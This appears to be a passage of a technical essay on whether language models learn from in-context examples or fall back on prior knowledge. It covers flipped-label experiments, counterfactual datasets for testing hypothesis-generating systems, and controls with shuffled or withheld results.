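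The analysis uses three measures. Truth alignment is accuracy, the share of answers that match the true label. Prior alignment is the share that match the answers the model gives without demonstrations. Prompt alignment is the share that match the label the demonstrations imply, which is the opposite of the true label when the labels are flipped.

Suppose a model labels ten film reviews. Without demonstrations, it gets the first nine right and the tenth wrong. After it sees flipped demonstrations, it gives the true label for the first five and the opposite label for the other five. Its truth alignment and prompt alignment are both 50 percent. Its prior alignment is 60 percent, because it repeats its correct answers on the first five reviews and its mistake on the tenth.

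Krishna Kumar defines the override rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and the label the demonstrations imply. When the labels are flipped, these two labels always differ, so the override rate is zero by definition and is not evidence about the models. Even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly, with a prompt alignment of 100 percent, would have an override rate of zero.

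The accuracy figures are more useful. They are percentages for sentences from film reviews, and a figure below 50 means that the model followed the flipped labels more often than the true ones.

| Model | No examples | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
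| Llama-3.2-3B, instruct | 63.8 | 90.7 | 76.1 | 71.7 | 68.0 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 84.2 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 80.7 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 78.3 | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruct | 48.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruct | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruct | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

Every model's accuracy was still falling between four and eight demonstrations, and eight was the most that Krishna Kumar tried. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had already fallen below 50 percent, as it also did on full-length film reviews (41.1 percent) and hate speech (34.6 percent). The demonstrations seem to have been gradually weakening a strong prior when the experiment stopped. The prompts also made the demonstrations less effective, since each one opened with an instruction to classify the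 review as POS or NEG, which encourages the ordinary reading of those labels.

The case for anchors is stronger on tasks with more than two classes. The labels on these tasks were rotated, so world news was labelled "sports", sports news was labelled "business", and so on. After eight such demonstrations, the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the true topic for 43.9 percent of articles and the rotated one for 20.8 percent. About 35 percent of its answers matched neither. The demonstrations had disrupted the model's use of the usual labels without teaching it the rotated ones, although it saw only about two examples of each topic.

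The claim that correct demonstrations merely refine the prior also holds only for some tasks. On film sentiment, 89.8 percent of the same model's answers with demonstrations matched its answers without them. On spotting duplicate questions, demonstrations raised its accuracy from 40.6 to 78.4 percent, and only 34.9 percent of its answers stayed the same.

### When the demonstrations win

With longer prompts, even very small models respond to swapped labels. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) tested seven models with about 1 billion parameters, using up to 32 demonstrations in which each label consistently stood in for another. When they scored the answers against the swapped labels, all seven models did better than they had without demonstrations, and they improved as the number of examples increased. This shows that the swapped labels had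 an effect, but not that the models followed them most of the time. A model that knows the task gives the usual labels when it sees no demonstrations, so its score starts low and can rise even if it still gives the usual labels more often than the swapped ones.

In other studies, demonstrations easily overrode the model's prior knowledge, but the tasks required the model to set aside less of it. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, replaced the labels of product reviews, film reviews and news articles with arbitrary words. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored near chance with few demonstrations, but its score rose above 80 percent with more. Even the 7-billion-parameter version scored well above chance with 32 demonstrations.

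They then kept the original labels and applied a fixed transformation to the text of the inputs. The large model stayed near or below chance however many demonstrations it was given. The task was still barely learnable, since a simple statistical classifier trained on the same examples scored about 50 percent, compared with 41 percent for guessing.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model combining tasks it already knows. In their account, it judges sentiment as usual and then swaps its answer for the new word. If the inputs are unreadable, it has no answer to swap. To test this, they tried 500 random sets of replacement words and measured how well the model learned each replacement without any reviews. The replacements it learned well this way also tended to work better as labels, though the correlations were modest, at 0.34 to 0.42.

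If they are right, the abstract condition overstates how much models learn. A model that appears to have learned a new relation between film reviews and symbols may have recognised sentiment analysis and learned two new names for its labels. Even a model that follows flipped labels may be combining familiar steps, since models already know how to give the opposite of an answer.

*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder conflict still. People who hear that robins have a certain kind of bone expect sparrows to have it too, and are less sure about whales. To see whether models also generalise along categories, the researchers invented a set of entities, grouped them by shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the continued pretraining of two models with 1 billion parameters. The models learned to extend a new property from one entity to its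 closest relative. The researchers then wrote prompts with facts that implied a different grouping. As the researchers repeated these facts, the models switched to extending the property to the closest relative in the prompt's grouping.

A few examples overrode a prior held in the weights, but that prior came from a few thousand training steps and concerned made-up words. It was much weaker than a model's prior about the word "positive", so the result does not contradict the claim that ordinary label words are hard to redefine.

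Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, studied models that answer questions about images. These models often say that a peacock pictured with three legs has two. The researchers added demonstrations with true answers, such as a five-legged dog labelled "5". With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters gained 27.2 points on surprising pictures, which contradicted its expectations, and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on surprising pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the surprising pictures.

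The demonstrations in this experiment showed the model that it should count the legs in the picture instead of recalling how many legs a peacock has. The model could already do both, and no label changed its meaning, so in Pan's terms this is closer to task recognition than to task learning. Demonstrations can therefore override a prior about the answer without teaching the model anything new. They had much less effect where the ability itself was weak. They did not reliably help Qwen3-VL count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, a task with no competing prior.

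Within a family of models, size affects how a model responds to flipped labels, as both PaLM and Qwen3-VL show, but it is a poor guide across families and years. Averaged over six tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters stayed around chance with 32 flipped demonstrations. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell below chance on three of five two-class tasks with only eight.

In one setting, the effect of size is reversed. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, put the test item among the demonstrations with a wrong label. A prompt might list "lime" as "gold" and then ask for the colour of lime. Smaller models tended to copy the wrong label, while larger ones, up to 40 billion parameters, more often answered from prior knowledge. This fits the earlier results if larger models are better at working out what the labels are evidence of, since a new rule best explains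 a prompt where every label is flipped, while a mistake best explains one wrong label among correct ones.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the number of demonstrations and the kind of conflict. Models of a few billion parameters readily rename classes and adopt new groupings of unfamiliar things. Eight demonstrations are usually too few to make them reverse the meaning of a common word. Nobody has yet compared all these conflicts on the same models with the same number of demonstrations.

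### Recognition and learning inside the model

If recognition and learning are separate abilities, different parts of the network may be responsible for them. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) looked for these parts among the attention heads, which are small components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has about a thousand of them.

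The researchers scored each head by its output at the point where the model is about to answer. Recognition heads push the model towards the task's label words as a group, and learning heads push it towards the correct label and away from the others. They then removed the top 3 percent of each kind from Llama 3 8B and measured its accuracy and how often it answered with any of the task's labels.

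Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100 percent to about 20, and accuracy fell sharply too. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 percent but the share of valid labels by only about 10, so the model usually still gave a valid label, but often the wrong one. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the example texts, which left no relation to learn, removing the learning heads made little difference. When they changed the labels to arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, removing the recognition heads had little effect, while removing the learning heads hurt performance as much as before.

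In another experiment, adding the outputs of recognition heads to prompts without demonstrations raised classification accuracy to about the level the model reaches with demonstrations. The outputs of learning heads helped less. They helped more than those of recognition heads when the task was to write a positive or negative film review, which has no fixed set of labels to recognise.

These experiments show that a model can lose one ability and largely keep the other. But the names of the heads overstate what the experiments show. "Recognition" here means finding the set of permitted labels, which is only part of knowing what the task is. The learning heads attend mainly to the new input and much less to the demonstrations, so they may only be detecting whether the new review is favourable. A model has to do that whether its labels are "positive" and "negative" or 0 and 1, so removing the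 heads would hurt performance in both cases. Flipped labels would be a better test, because a head that carries the demonstrated rule should push the model towards the flipped label, while a head that carries the prior should push it towards the usual one.

In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 saved versions of each model, spread evenly over its pretraining. They measured recognition by accuracy with random labels and learning by accuracy with abstract labels. They counted it as competition when one accuracy rose and the other fell from one version to the next, each by more than a point. The intensity of the competition is the loss divided by the gain, so if recognition gains 4 points while learning loses 2, the intensity is 0.5.

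All eight models in this comparison showed some competition, and a few showed it more than half the time. Models with more intense competition tended to end up less accurate with correct labels (correlation −0.59). Within the Pythia family, competition generally began earlier in larger models but was less intense.

The evidence that one ability suppresses the other is thin, however, because two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Recognition and learning usually peaked at different points in training, which is a more practical finding. Combining the version best at recognition with the version best at learning allowed two small models to outperform a single model with more than twice as many parameters, although combining models often helps for other reasons too.

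### What a predicted label leaves out

All of these tests score predicted labels, but a model may behave differently when it writes a hypothesis. Suppose it sees 32 hotel reviews with flipped labels and labels the next warm review "negative". Asked for the rule, it may still write that negative reviews complain about the room, because almost every description of negative reviews in its pretraining data says something similar. It would then have used the examples for its prediction but its prior for the hypothesis. In the study by Liu, Yu and He, flipped labels had a small effect on most of GPT-4o's proposals, but this does not rule out a large effect on its predictions.

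Success on a relabelling test can also mislead, because a model that does well with abstract labels may have learned only which class is called 0. If it then writes that the reviews in class 0 contain complaints, it learned the label from the demonstrations but may have got the idea of complaints from its prior knowledge. A researcher who wants to discover what distinguishes two groups of reviews needs that idea to come from the data. Flipping or renaming the labels cannot test whether it did, because the reviews are still grouped in the same way and the familiar explanation still separates them.

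## Building data that contradict what the model knows

To make the familiar explanation fail, researchers have to build a counterfactual dataset, changing the inputs so that praise no longer separates the two groups of reviews but another pattern does. A model that still proposes praise is drawing on its prior, because nothing in the reviews supports that rule. If it proposes the new pattern, it almost certainly found it in the reviews.

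Real data with a published answer rarely make it possible to separate what a model already knew from what it learned from the data. *DiscoveryBench* (2024) gave models research questions from published papers, along with the datasets behind them, and scored from 0 to 100 how closely each hypothesis matched the published finding. In one condition the models got only the question and a description of the data. Meta's Llama-3 scored 11.5 in that condition and 12.1 when it could write code to analyse the data. The 11.5 may include remembered findings as well as lucky guesses, and it is unclear how much of the 12.1 came from the data. GPT-4o scored 0.0 without the data and 15.5 with them, but *DiscoveryBench* attributes the zero to GPT-4o's refusal to guess, so it is not evidence of what the model remembered.

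### Reversing, planting and hiding

One option is to reverse a pattern the model knows, as *HypoBench* did with data in which students with an F in maths were admitted. The known pattern and the reversed one cannot both be true, so a proposal's content usually shows which one it follows. The drawback is that the model has to both find the reversed pattern and accept it against a strong prior, and a failure could come from either.

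Researchers can also plant a pattern that the model's prior knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. For example, they might make positive reviews mention an odd number of nights. This is closer to real research, where an unknown finding is usually unexpected but seldom the opposite of what everyone believes. It works only if the model would not propose the pattern without seeing the examples, so researchers need a prior-only baseline to check this.

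The last option avoids inventing a pattern by keeping the real data and hiding the names that trigger recall, so that "month" becomes "x1" and "fungi" becomes "group C". But a good analyst would also use those names to judge which variables could plausibly affect which. If a model does worse without them, it may have lost either a memorised answer or a legitimate aid to reasoning.

### Fungi in spring

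In *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection*, Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha (2026) used reversal to test DiscoPER, a system that searches a dataset for patterns without a research question from the user. In each round, a language model (by default a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet) reads a summary of the table and sometimes a few images, then writes one hypothesis and code to test it. The system accepts the hypothesis if the effect size is at least 0.2 and the p-value is at most 0.05, both on the data used to develop the test and on held-out data. Every five rounds, a step called Reflect reviews the accepted and rejected hypotheses and suggests where to look next.

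The data came from iNaturalist, a site where volunteers post wildlife photographs with dates and locations. The smaller dataset has 800 observations of eight species, among them the red fox, the barn swallow, the monarch butterfly and the fly agaric, a red toadstool. DiscoPER found eight of the nine patterns that the researchers had collected from the ecological literature. But Claude may well have read that literature and used the table only to confirm what it remembered. So the researchers built a second version, iNatDisco-800-CF, by changing five relations in the table and leaving the photographs unchanged.

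| Known relation | Change to the table | Intended new relation |
|---|---|---|
| Birds move north in spring | Bird latitudes set near the species average in every month | No seasonal movement |
| Fungi fruit in autumn | 70% of fungal records moved to March–May | Fungi peak in spring |
| More species live near the equator | 60% of records below 30° latitude removed | Fewer species near the equator |
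| Large mammals have wide ranges | Mammal latitudes narrowed, insect latitudes widened | Insects have the wider ranges |
| Plants peak in spring and summer | 65% of plant records moved to November–February | Plants peak in winter |

Zhao and colleagues checked that the changes had taken effect. The correlation between month and bird latitude was 0.02, and 77 percent of the fungal records fell in spring. Mammal latitudes had a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees, compared with 14.8 for insects.

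Over 50 rounds, the model kept proposing hypotheses from its internal knowledge, such as an autumn peak for fungi, and by the researchers' count, the share of hypotheses based on the data shrank. The model proposed more data-based hypotheses with Reflect than without it. Most proposals failed held-out testing, and the ones that passed matched the altered table. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system's final discoveries are grounded in the data even when the data contradict what the model knows.

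That is a fair conclusion about the output of the whole system, but it is little evidence about the model that writes the hypotheses. When 77 percent of fungal records fall in spring, a competent statistical test will reject an autumn peak wherever the hypothesis came from. The shrinking share of data-based proposals is also hard to interpret. The model is prompted for something different from all earlier attempts, and in a separate run on a larger dataset, the proportion of proposals that passed testing fell over successive rounds. Once the model has proposed the patterns it can see in the data, it may have little left to draw on except its prior.

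Some of the changes are not clean reversals. The first removes a pattern without replacing it. The third concerns the number of species, which can hardly vary much in a dataset of eight, and thinning out the records need not remove any species. Two of the planted patterns match what a model would correctly recall about Australia, because March to May is autumn in the southern hemisphere and November to February is mostly summer. A model could rule out the southern hemisphere by checking the latitude column. Redrawing the insect latitudes presumably also erased the monarch's northward migration, a known relation that is not on the list.

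Any copy of this design should test the direction of the effect as well as its size. DiscoPER's stated thresholds use the absolute size of the effect. In the altered table, a two-sided comparison of autumn with spring gives a large and significant effect with the wrong sign, so the claim "more fungi in autumn" would meet both thresholds. Zhao and colleagues report that the system rejected such claims, so another part of the system probably checks the sign against the claim.

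### What a look at the data proves

Zhao and colleagues counted a proposal as data-based if, while writing it, the model called a tool that examined the dataset. They treat the rest as roughly the proposals that came from internal knowledge. This measure can be wrong in both directions. Suppose the model counts the records for each species and then writes that fungi peak in autumn. The proposal counts as data-based, although the species counts are irrelevant to it and the table contradicts it. Conversely, the prompt already contains column statistics and sample rows, so a model could propose a spring peak based on the spring dates there without calling any tool. Strictly, the falling share of data-based proposals shows only that the model called such tools for a smaller fraction of its proposals.

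Another of their experiments hints at how much the system benefited from familiar subject matter. Using the unaltered data, they gave it a few facts to treat as already known, including that fungi peak in autumn and that monarchs migrate. The share of proposals that passed testing fell from 72.7 to 45.5 percent, although the system still found seven of the nine patterns. The share may have fallen because many of the earlier successes had restated common knowledge.

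### Sorting twenty proposals

A reversal lets researchers judge proposals by their content, which is better evidence than a log of tool calls. Suppose a researcher runs a model 20 times on the altered fungi table and 20 times on the original, and takes one proposal about fungi from each run. The counts here are invented.

| What the proposal fits | Example | Altered table | Original table |
|---|---|---|---|
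| Known pattern only | Fungi peak in autumn | 8 | 13 |
| Planted pattern only | Fungi peak in spring | 6 | 0 |
| Both | Fungal sightings vary with the season | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | Fungi live further north than dandelions | 4 | 4 |

The six proposals of a spring peak very probably came from the altered data, since the model never made that proposal from the original table. The eight proposals of an autumn peak contradict the altered data, so they came from the model's prior. The 13 autumn proposals in the original column could have come from either the data or the prior.

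The two vague proposals fit both patterns, so they can't show whether the model drew on the data or on prior knowledge, and the calculation should exclude them. Counting them as successes because they are true of the altered table would overstate how often the model follows the data. Of the 14 proposals that fit only one pattern, 6 (43 percent) follow the data. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 18 to 71 percent.

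These counts can mislead if the planted pattern is faint. Suppose the researcher had moved fewer records, so that 40 of 100 fungal records fall in spring and 30 in autumn. The model reads a random 20 of them. In about a third of such samples, spring records do not outnumber autumn ones. A typical sample has 8 spring records and 6 autumn ones. If each spring record favours a spring peak by 6 to 1 and each autumn record favours an autumn peak by 6 to 1, the sample has a net surplus of 2 spring records, which gives odds of 36 to 1 for spring. A model that starts at 1,000 to 1 for autumn should still favour autumn by about 28 to 1. It would propose autumn in nearly every run, and the researcher would report that it had ignored the data, although it had weighed every row correctly.

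To prevent this, the researcher can check that a simple statistical test detects the planted pattern in exactly the rows the model sees. Planting the pattern at several strengths is better still. If the share of spring proposals rises with the strength of the pattern, the model is using the data, even if it mostly proposes autumn when the pattern is weak.

A strong reversal has the opposite problem, because it can make the data look corrupt. If a photograph of a toadstool among fallen leaves is dated April, there is good reason to distrust the date. Suppose the model had added in five of the eight autumn proposals that the months looked wrong. In those runs it would have noticed the reversal and explained it as an error, much as GPT-4o left out the mislabelled reviews in Liu, Yu and He's case study. The data would then have influenced 11 of the 14 proposals that take a side, although only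 6 adopted the planted pattern. Researchers can ask the model to report suspected data errors in a separate field and give those runs their own row in the results table. They can also plant a pattern that doesn't contradict anything the model knows.

### Whether a planted pattern is really new

A pattern invented for a dataset can still be easy to guess from prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues planted eight patterns in 5,000 computer-drawn images of coloured shapes, so that the model would have no prior knowledge of them. DiscoPER found three. Two were that temperature falls as elevation rises and that red shapes are more common in autumn. A model could easily guess both, since mountains are colder higher up and maple leaves turn red in autumn. The third, that items in category A were warmer, had no obvious source in general knowledge. The five misses don't show that DiscoPER can't learn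 from data, because it often proposed the right visual pattern but couldn't confirm it with its noisy automatic image labels.

In *HypoBench*, Liu and colleagues draw some rules at random to guard against guessing. In the election data, for example, random weights link features of a person's posts to the party they vote for, so the direction of an effect need not match common sense. The features are embedded in ordinary text, so the model must notice them before it can relate them to the vote. With a single true feature and no noise, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 recovered 93.8 percent of the rules. On rules that combined features in the most complicated ways, it recovered 38.8 percent, still the highest of the four models.

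A rule can still turn out to be sensible by chance, which is one reason models did fairly well on college admissions without any data. The discovery rate also rewards true features without penalising false ones, so a model that listed many rules, some familiar and some strange, might score well without having learned which were true. Guessing is less likely to work on the inverted admissions data, where Qwen's score fell to zero when the researchers added many irrelevant features.

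OpenHypBench, the benchmark in *Searching for What Matters*, keeps real column names and requires more detailed hypotheses. Its 15 tables have 53 to 65 columns and between one and ten million rows. Each hypothesis has to include the variables, the direction and size of the effect, and any conditions on it. The evaluator has access to the hidden causal model that generated the data, so it can set a variable to a chosen value, rerun the causal model and measure the change in the outcome. The hypothesized effect size has to be within 10 percent of the measured one. For example, if the hypothesis is that a long gap since the last purchase makes customers six percentage points more likely to leave, the measured effect has to be between about 5.5 and 6.7 points.

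The best system, HypAgent, reached an F1 score of 0.49, and the runner-up, Claude Code, reached 0.35. F1 combines precision with recall, which here is the share of planted mechanisms that a system found. Knowing which variables usually matter was not enough to do well, because in 69 percent of its misses HypAgent had found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong.

The planted mechanisms may still be close to what the tested systems would have guessed. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the candidate mechanisms from the column names, without seeing any data, and was told to make each one "plausible in the supplied domain". It also suggested the size of each effect. The language models tested were all Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer. In effect, the planted mechanisms began as a related model's guesses from prior knowledge alone. No system was run without data, so nobody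 knows how many of the mechanisms Sonnet would have proposed without it.

A version of Sonnet that could not run code, and saw only 1,000 rows and a summary of each column, still recovered 33 percent of the mechanisms. The standard error of a comparison between two groups of 500 rows is about three percentage points if the outcome occurs half the time, so even an exact calculation would estimate a six-point effect to within 10 percent of its true size only about 15 percent of the time. Larger effects are easier to estimate, and the model had several attempts per table, but some of its correct answers may have come from priors it shares with Opus about which effects are plausible.

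Equations are perhaps the clearest case of recall. The usual test for systems that find equations in data uses 100 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the error of Llama-3.1-8B on these formulas dropped abruptly within the first few attempts, as one would expect if the model was reciting them. They wrote 239 replacement equations. For 111 of these, they solved a Feynman equation for a different variable, as when E = ½mv² becomes v = √(2E/m). The other 128 add an invented term to familiar ones. For example, an equation for the rate of a chemical reaction might combine the standard term −kA, where A is a concentration, with an unfamiliar one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

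One baseline received the description of each problem but no numbers. The scores below give the share of problems for which a system found the right form of equation, ignoring constants. The scores for the other two benchmarks measure different things, so comparisons between rows mean little.

| Benchmark | Guard against recall | Without data | Best with data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypoBench, simplest rules | Random rules, features embedded in text | Under 20% to over 50%, by task | 93.8% |
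| OpenHypBench | New mechanisms under real column names | Not run | F1 of 0.49 |
| LLM-SRBench, rearranged equations | Known law in an unfamiliar form | 7.2% | 31.5% |
| LLM-SRBench, invented terms | A new term added to known ones | 0 to 4.5%, by subject | 9.9 to 28.1%, by subject |

For equations, the data clearly helped. But Shojaee and colleagues had already removed the rearranged equations that a model could write without data, so the 7.2 percent reflects only what their filter missed and is a poor measure of how much physics the models know. The filter also becomes less effective as models improve. The systems in the comparison ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, all from 2024 or earlier, and current models are far better at the algebra needed to rearrange a remembered equation. Anyone who uses the benchmark with a newer model should first rerun the no-data baseline.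 The invented terms are probably harder to guess without data, although GPT-4o both wrote them and judged whether they were new, with two human experts checking that the results were plausible.

### Hiding the names

Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, combined planted mechanisms with hidden names. They took mechanisms from 244 papers and attached each to an unrelated real dataset. They replaced the papers' terms with descriptions of each variable's role, such as the factor under study or the stage of the process. A separate model read only the finished hypothesis and predicted whether the outcome would rise, fall or stay the same under new conditions.

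The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced hypotheses that gave the right direction in 64.9 percent of comparisons on easy tasks and 50.8 percent on hard ones. A correct description of the mechanism scored 87.6 and 82.9 percent, and an empty hypothesis scored about 17 percent on both. A mismatched hypothesis scored 38.1 and 39.9 percent, so a wrong explanation can still get many directions right. On the hard tasks, every agent built on a model other than GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the mismatched hypothesis, partly because Xie and colleagues scored failed runs as empty hypotheses.

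On a subset of 40 tasks, they also gave two agents ready-made summaries of how the outcome varied in the data the agents already had. Scores rose by 10 points for both, so the agents had not been using all the usable evidence in the tables. The experiment did not include a version with the original terms restored, which would show how much the names contribute.

*Elephants Never Forget* (2024), by Bordt and colleagues, provides a method for that kind of comparison. The first step is to check whether a model has memorised a table. In the header test, the model is given the opening rows of a well-known dataset, cut off mid-word, and has to continue. In one example, the rows come from the Adult census table, also one of OpenHypBench's sources, and stop at "Handlers-cleane". The model completed the word and continued with further rows, which a researcher can compare with the real file.

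Bordt and colleagues then present the same prediction task in four forms. The first is the original table. A perturbed version changes the values slightly, so that the rows no longer match any the model has memorised. A renamed version also disguises the column names, and a standardised version puts the numbers on a common scale, so that an age no longer looks like an age. The relation between the columns and the outcome stays essentially the same, so a simple statistical classifier should do about equally well on all four. If the language model does worse from one version to the next, the drop is an estimate of how much it relied on what the researchers removed.

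Suppose a model scores 90 percent on the original table, 84 on the perturbed one, 83 on the renamed one and 75 on the standardised one. The first drop of six points suggests that the model had memorised rows, because small changes to the values leave their meaning intact. The last drop of eight points is ambiguous. The model may be unable to use a fact it remembers about age and income, or it may handle unlabelled decimals badly. Testing a second table that the model cannot have seen, such as one collected after its training, helps to separate these explanations. If standardising that table also lowers accuracy by about eight points, there is little reason to attribute the original drop to memory of the first table.

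The same four versions would work for stated hypotheses. The researcher would count how often the model proposes each relation in repeated runs. A relation that the model proposes only under the original names probably depended on those names. If the model proposes a relation in all four versions, it can evidently find that relation from the numbers alone, though it may still have recalled it when the original names were there.

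## Keeping the examples but scrambling what they say

Researchers can also keep a table's words and scramble its numbers, the reverse of renaming its columns. This fixes a weakness in the comparison with the prior-only baseline. Taking thirty labelled hotel reviews out of a prompt removes the link between reviews and labels, which is what the test is about, but it also makes the prompt much shorter and removes thirty samples of what guests in this collection write about. Any of these differences could explain a change in the hypotheses.

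### What else goes missing

Researchers disagree about whether length matters by itself. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two open models did worse as their prompts filled up with whitespace, which contains nothing to distract them. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found otherwise with ordinary filler. When small open models had to find a code number in a long prompt, surrounding it with random words or numbers barely hurt four of the five. On exam questions, about 4,000 tokens of such filler lowered one model's accuracy only from 59.1 to 57.5 percent, while whitespace lowered it to 36.0. Whitespace seems to hurt performance by itself, and nobody can predict what a shorter prompt will do to a given model.

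The loss of cues about the task is easier to measure. Wang and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to count legs in altered animal pictures. It was correct 32.1 percent of the time without demonstrations and 54.4 percent with 16. Replacing the pictures in the demonstrations with blank ones of the same size lowered accuracy to 28.4 percent, so extra length did not help. Sixteen demonstrations of counting plain shapes gave 43.5 percent accuracy. They produced about half of the full gain without showing any animals, presumably by making it clear that the task was to count.

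A researcher can hold length and subject nearly constant by keeping the examples and changing only their labels. The shuffled version gives each review another review's label, and the withheld version removes the labels. Shuffled labels, like the random labels in Pan and colleagues' test, preserve the set of possible answers and their format. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) concludes that models that process speech learn mostly the possible answers and format from their examples, because the models kept to the required format however the researchers paired recordings with labels.

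Shuffling the labels, like flipping them, can distinguish a model that ignored the labels from one whose prior the labels confirmed, unless that prior is too strong for thirty labels to shift. Each run needs a fresh shuffle because any single shuffle can create a pattern by chance.

### A hundred probes and ten claims

In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) applied both controls to stated hypotheses. They pre-registered the predictions and pass marks for each stage before making that stage's model calls. The hypotheses concern two public machine-learning benchmarks, which are in effect large lookup tables. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small image classifiers, each with six connections that each carry one of five operations, including "none", which removes the connection. HPOBench covers 30,000 combinations of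 five settings of a simple network, such as its depth.

Each hypothesis names a change, a condition and a direction. One example is that setting connection 2 to a 3×3 convolution, a standard image filter, helps less when connection 0 is missing. To check it, let Δ(x) be the change in accuracy when network x receives the new setting, and compute

d = (mean Δ where the condition holds) − (mean Δ where it does not).

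On NAS-Bench-201, the claim is true if d has the stated sign and is at least 2 percentage points in size on all three image datasets. For this example, d is −1.93, −2.73 and −2.57, so the claim is false because the first value is 0.07 points short of the threshold. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 (11 percent) are true. On HPOBench, the threshold is half a point, and 41 of the 296 claims (14 percent) are true.

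In the main condition, the model first designs 100 probes. Each probe applies one change to one network, and the model reads the resulting change in accuracy. It then proposes ten claims. For the controls, Yang and Shi reused the probes and repeated only the proposal step, with the results either shuffled among the probes or left out. Each condition had 24 runs.

### Truth beyond what other models expect

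Precision alone would reward a model for proposing only what everyone knows. Yang and Shi therefore asked a panel of other models to rate every possible claim without seeing any data (there are other ways to elicit a prior). For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the panel was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The researchers then calibrated the ratings, adjusting them to fit how often claims with similar ratings and of a similar kind were true. The score of a run is

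R = Σ (T − π),

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the panel's calibrated probability.

Suppose a run makes three claims. The panel gives the first a probability of 0.80, and it is true, which adds 0.20 to R. The second has a probability of 0.25 and is also true, which adds 0.75. The third has a probability of 0.60 and is false, which subtracts 0.60. R is 0.35, because the panel expected 1.65 true claims and the run produced two.

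Suppose another run makes three claims that the panel puts at 0.10 each, and only one is true. R is 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.70. The score has doubled although precision has halved, from two in three to one in three. Something similar happened in the study when GPT-6 Astra was given instructions that Yang and Shi had evolved to raise an AI judge's ratings for novelty and quality. Its R on NAS-Bench-201 rose by 1.04 while its precision fell from 69 to 26 percent. Yang and Shi count a gain in R as an improvement only if precision is at least 80 percent of the comparison's.

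### Real, withheld and shuffled results

The table shows GPT-6 Astra's precision in each condition and how much higher R was in the runs given real results. The precision figures for shuffled results follow from the ratios that Yang and Shi report.

| What the model had | NAS-Bench-201: precision | Lead in R of real results | HPOBench: precision | Lead in R of real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
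| Probes with real results | 50% | – | 95% | – |
| Probes, results withheld | 69% | 0.89 | 90% | 0.85 |
| Probes, results shuffled | about 19% | 1.40 | about 58% | 1.42 |
| No probes, ten claims | 69% | 1.60 | 90% | 0.94 |
| No probes, 40 claims cut to ten | 82% | 0.88 | 97% | 0.09 |

The model did better with real results than with either control on both benchmarks, as Yang and Shi had predicted. Since the probes were identical, the model must have used the information in the results.

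The table also shows that comparing against runs with no probes measures more than the effect of the results. On NAS-Bench-201, runs with real results beat runs with no probes by 1.60, but beat runs with the results withheld by only 0.89. The other 0.71 seems to come from designing the experiments and having them in the prompt. Some of it may be drift, because the runs without probes were done on an earlier day, and repeating such runs moved R by up to 0.3. On HPOBench, the difference corresponding to this 0.71 is only 0.09.

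HPOBench gives clearer evidence that the data helped, because precision rose there too. On NAS-Bench-201, the claims were true less often with real results than with none. Yang and Shi later split R into credit for true claims and penalties for false ones. Real results brought slightly less credit than withheld results (−0.12), so the whole gain in R came from lower penalties. The false claims made with real results were ones the panel had also doubted, and R penalizes those only lightly.

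Still, the data seem to have changed what GPT-6 Astra proposed. In 96 runs without probes, none of its 954 claims about NAS-Bench-201 described how two working connections affect each other. Nearly all were about missing connections or the operation that the change would replace. After it read real results, 60 percent of its claims were about working connections. The panel expected a third of all the claims in those runs to be true, and half were.

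### Why wrong results can be worse than none

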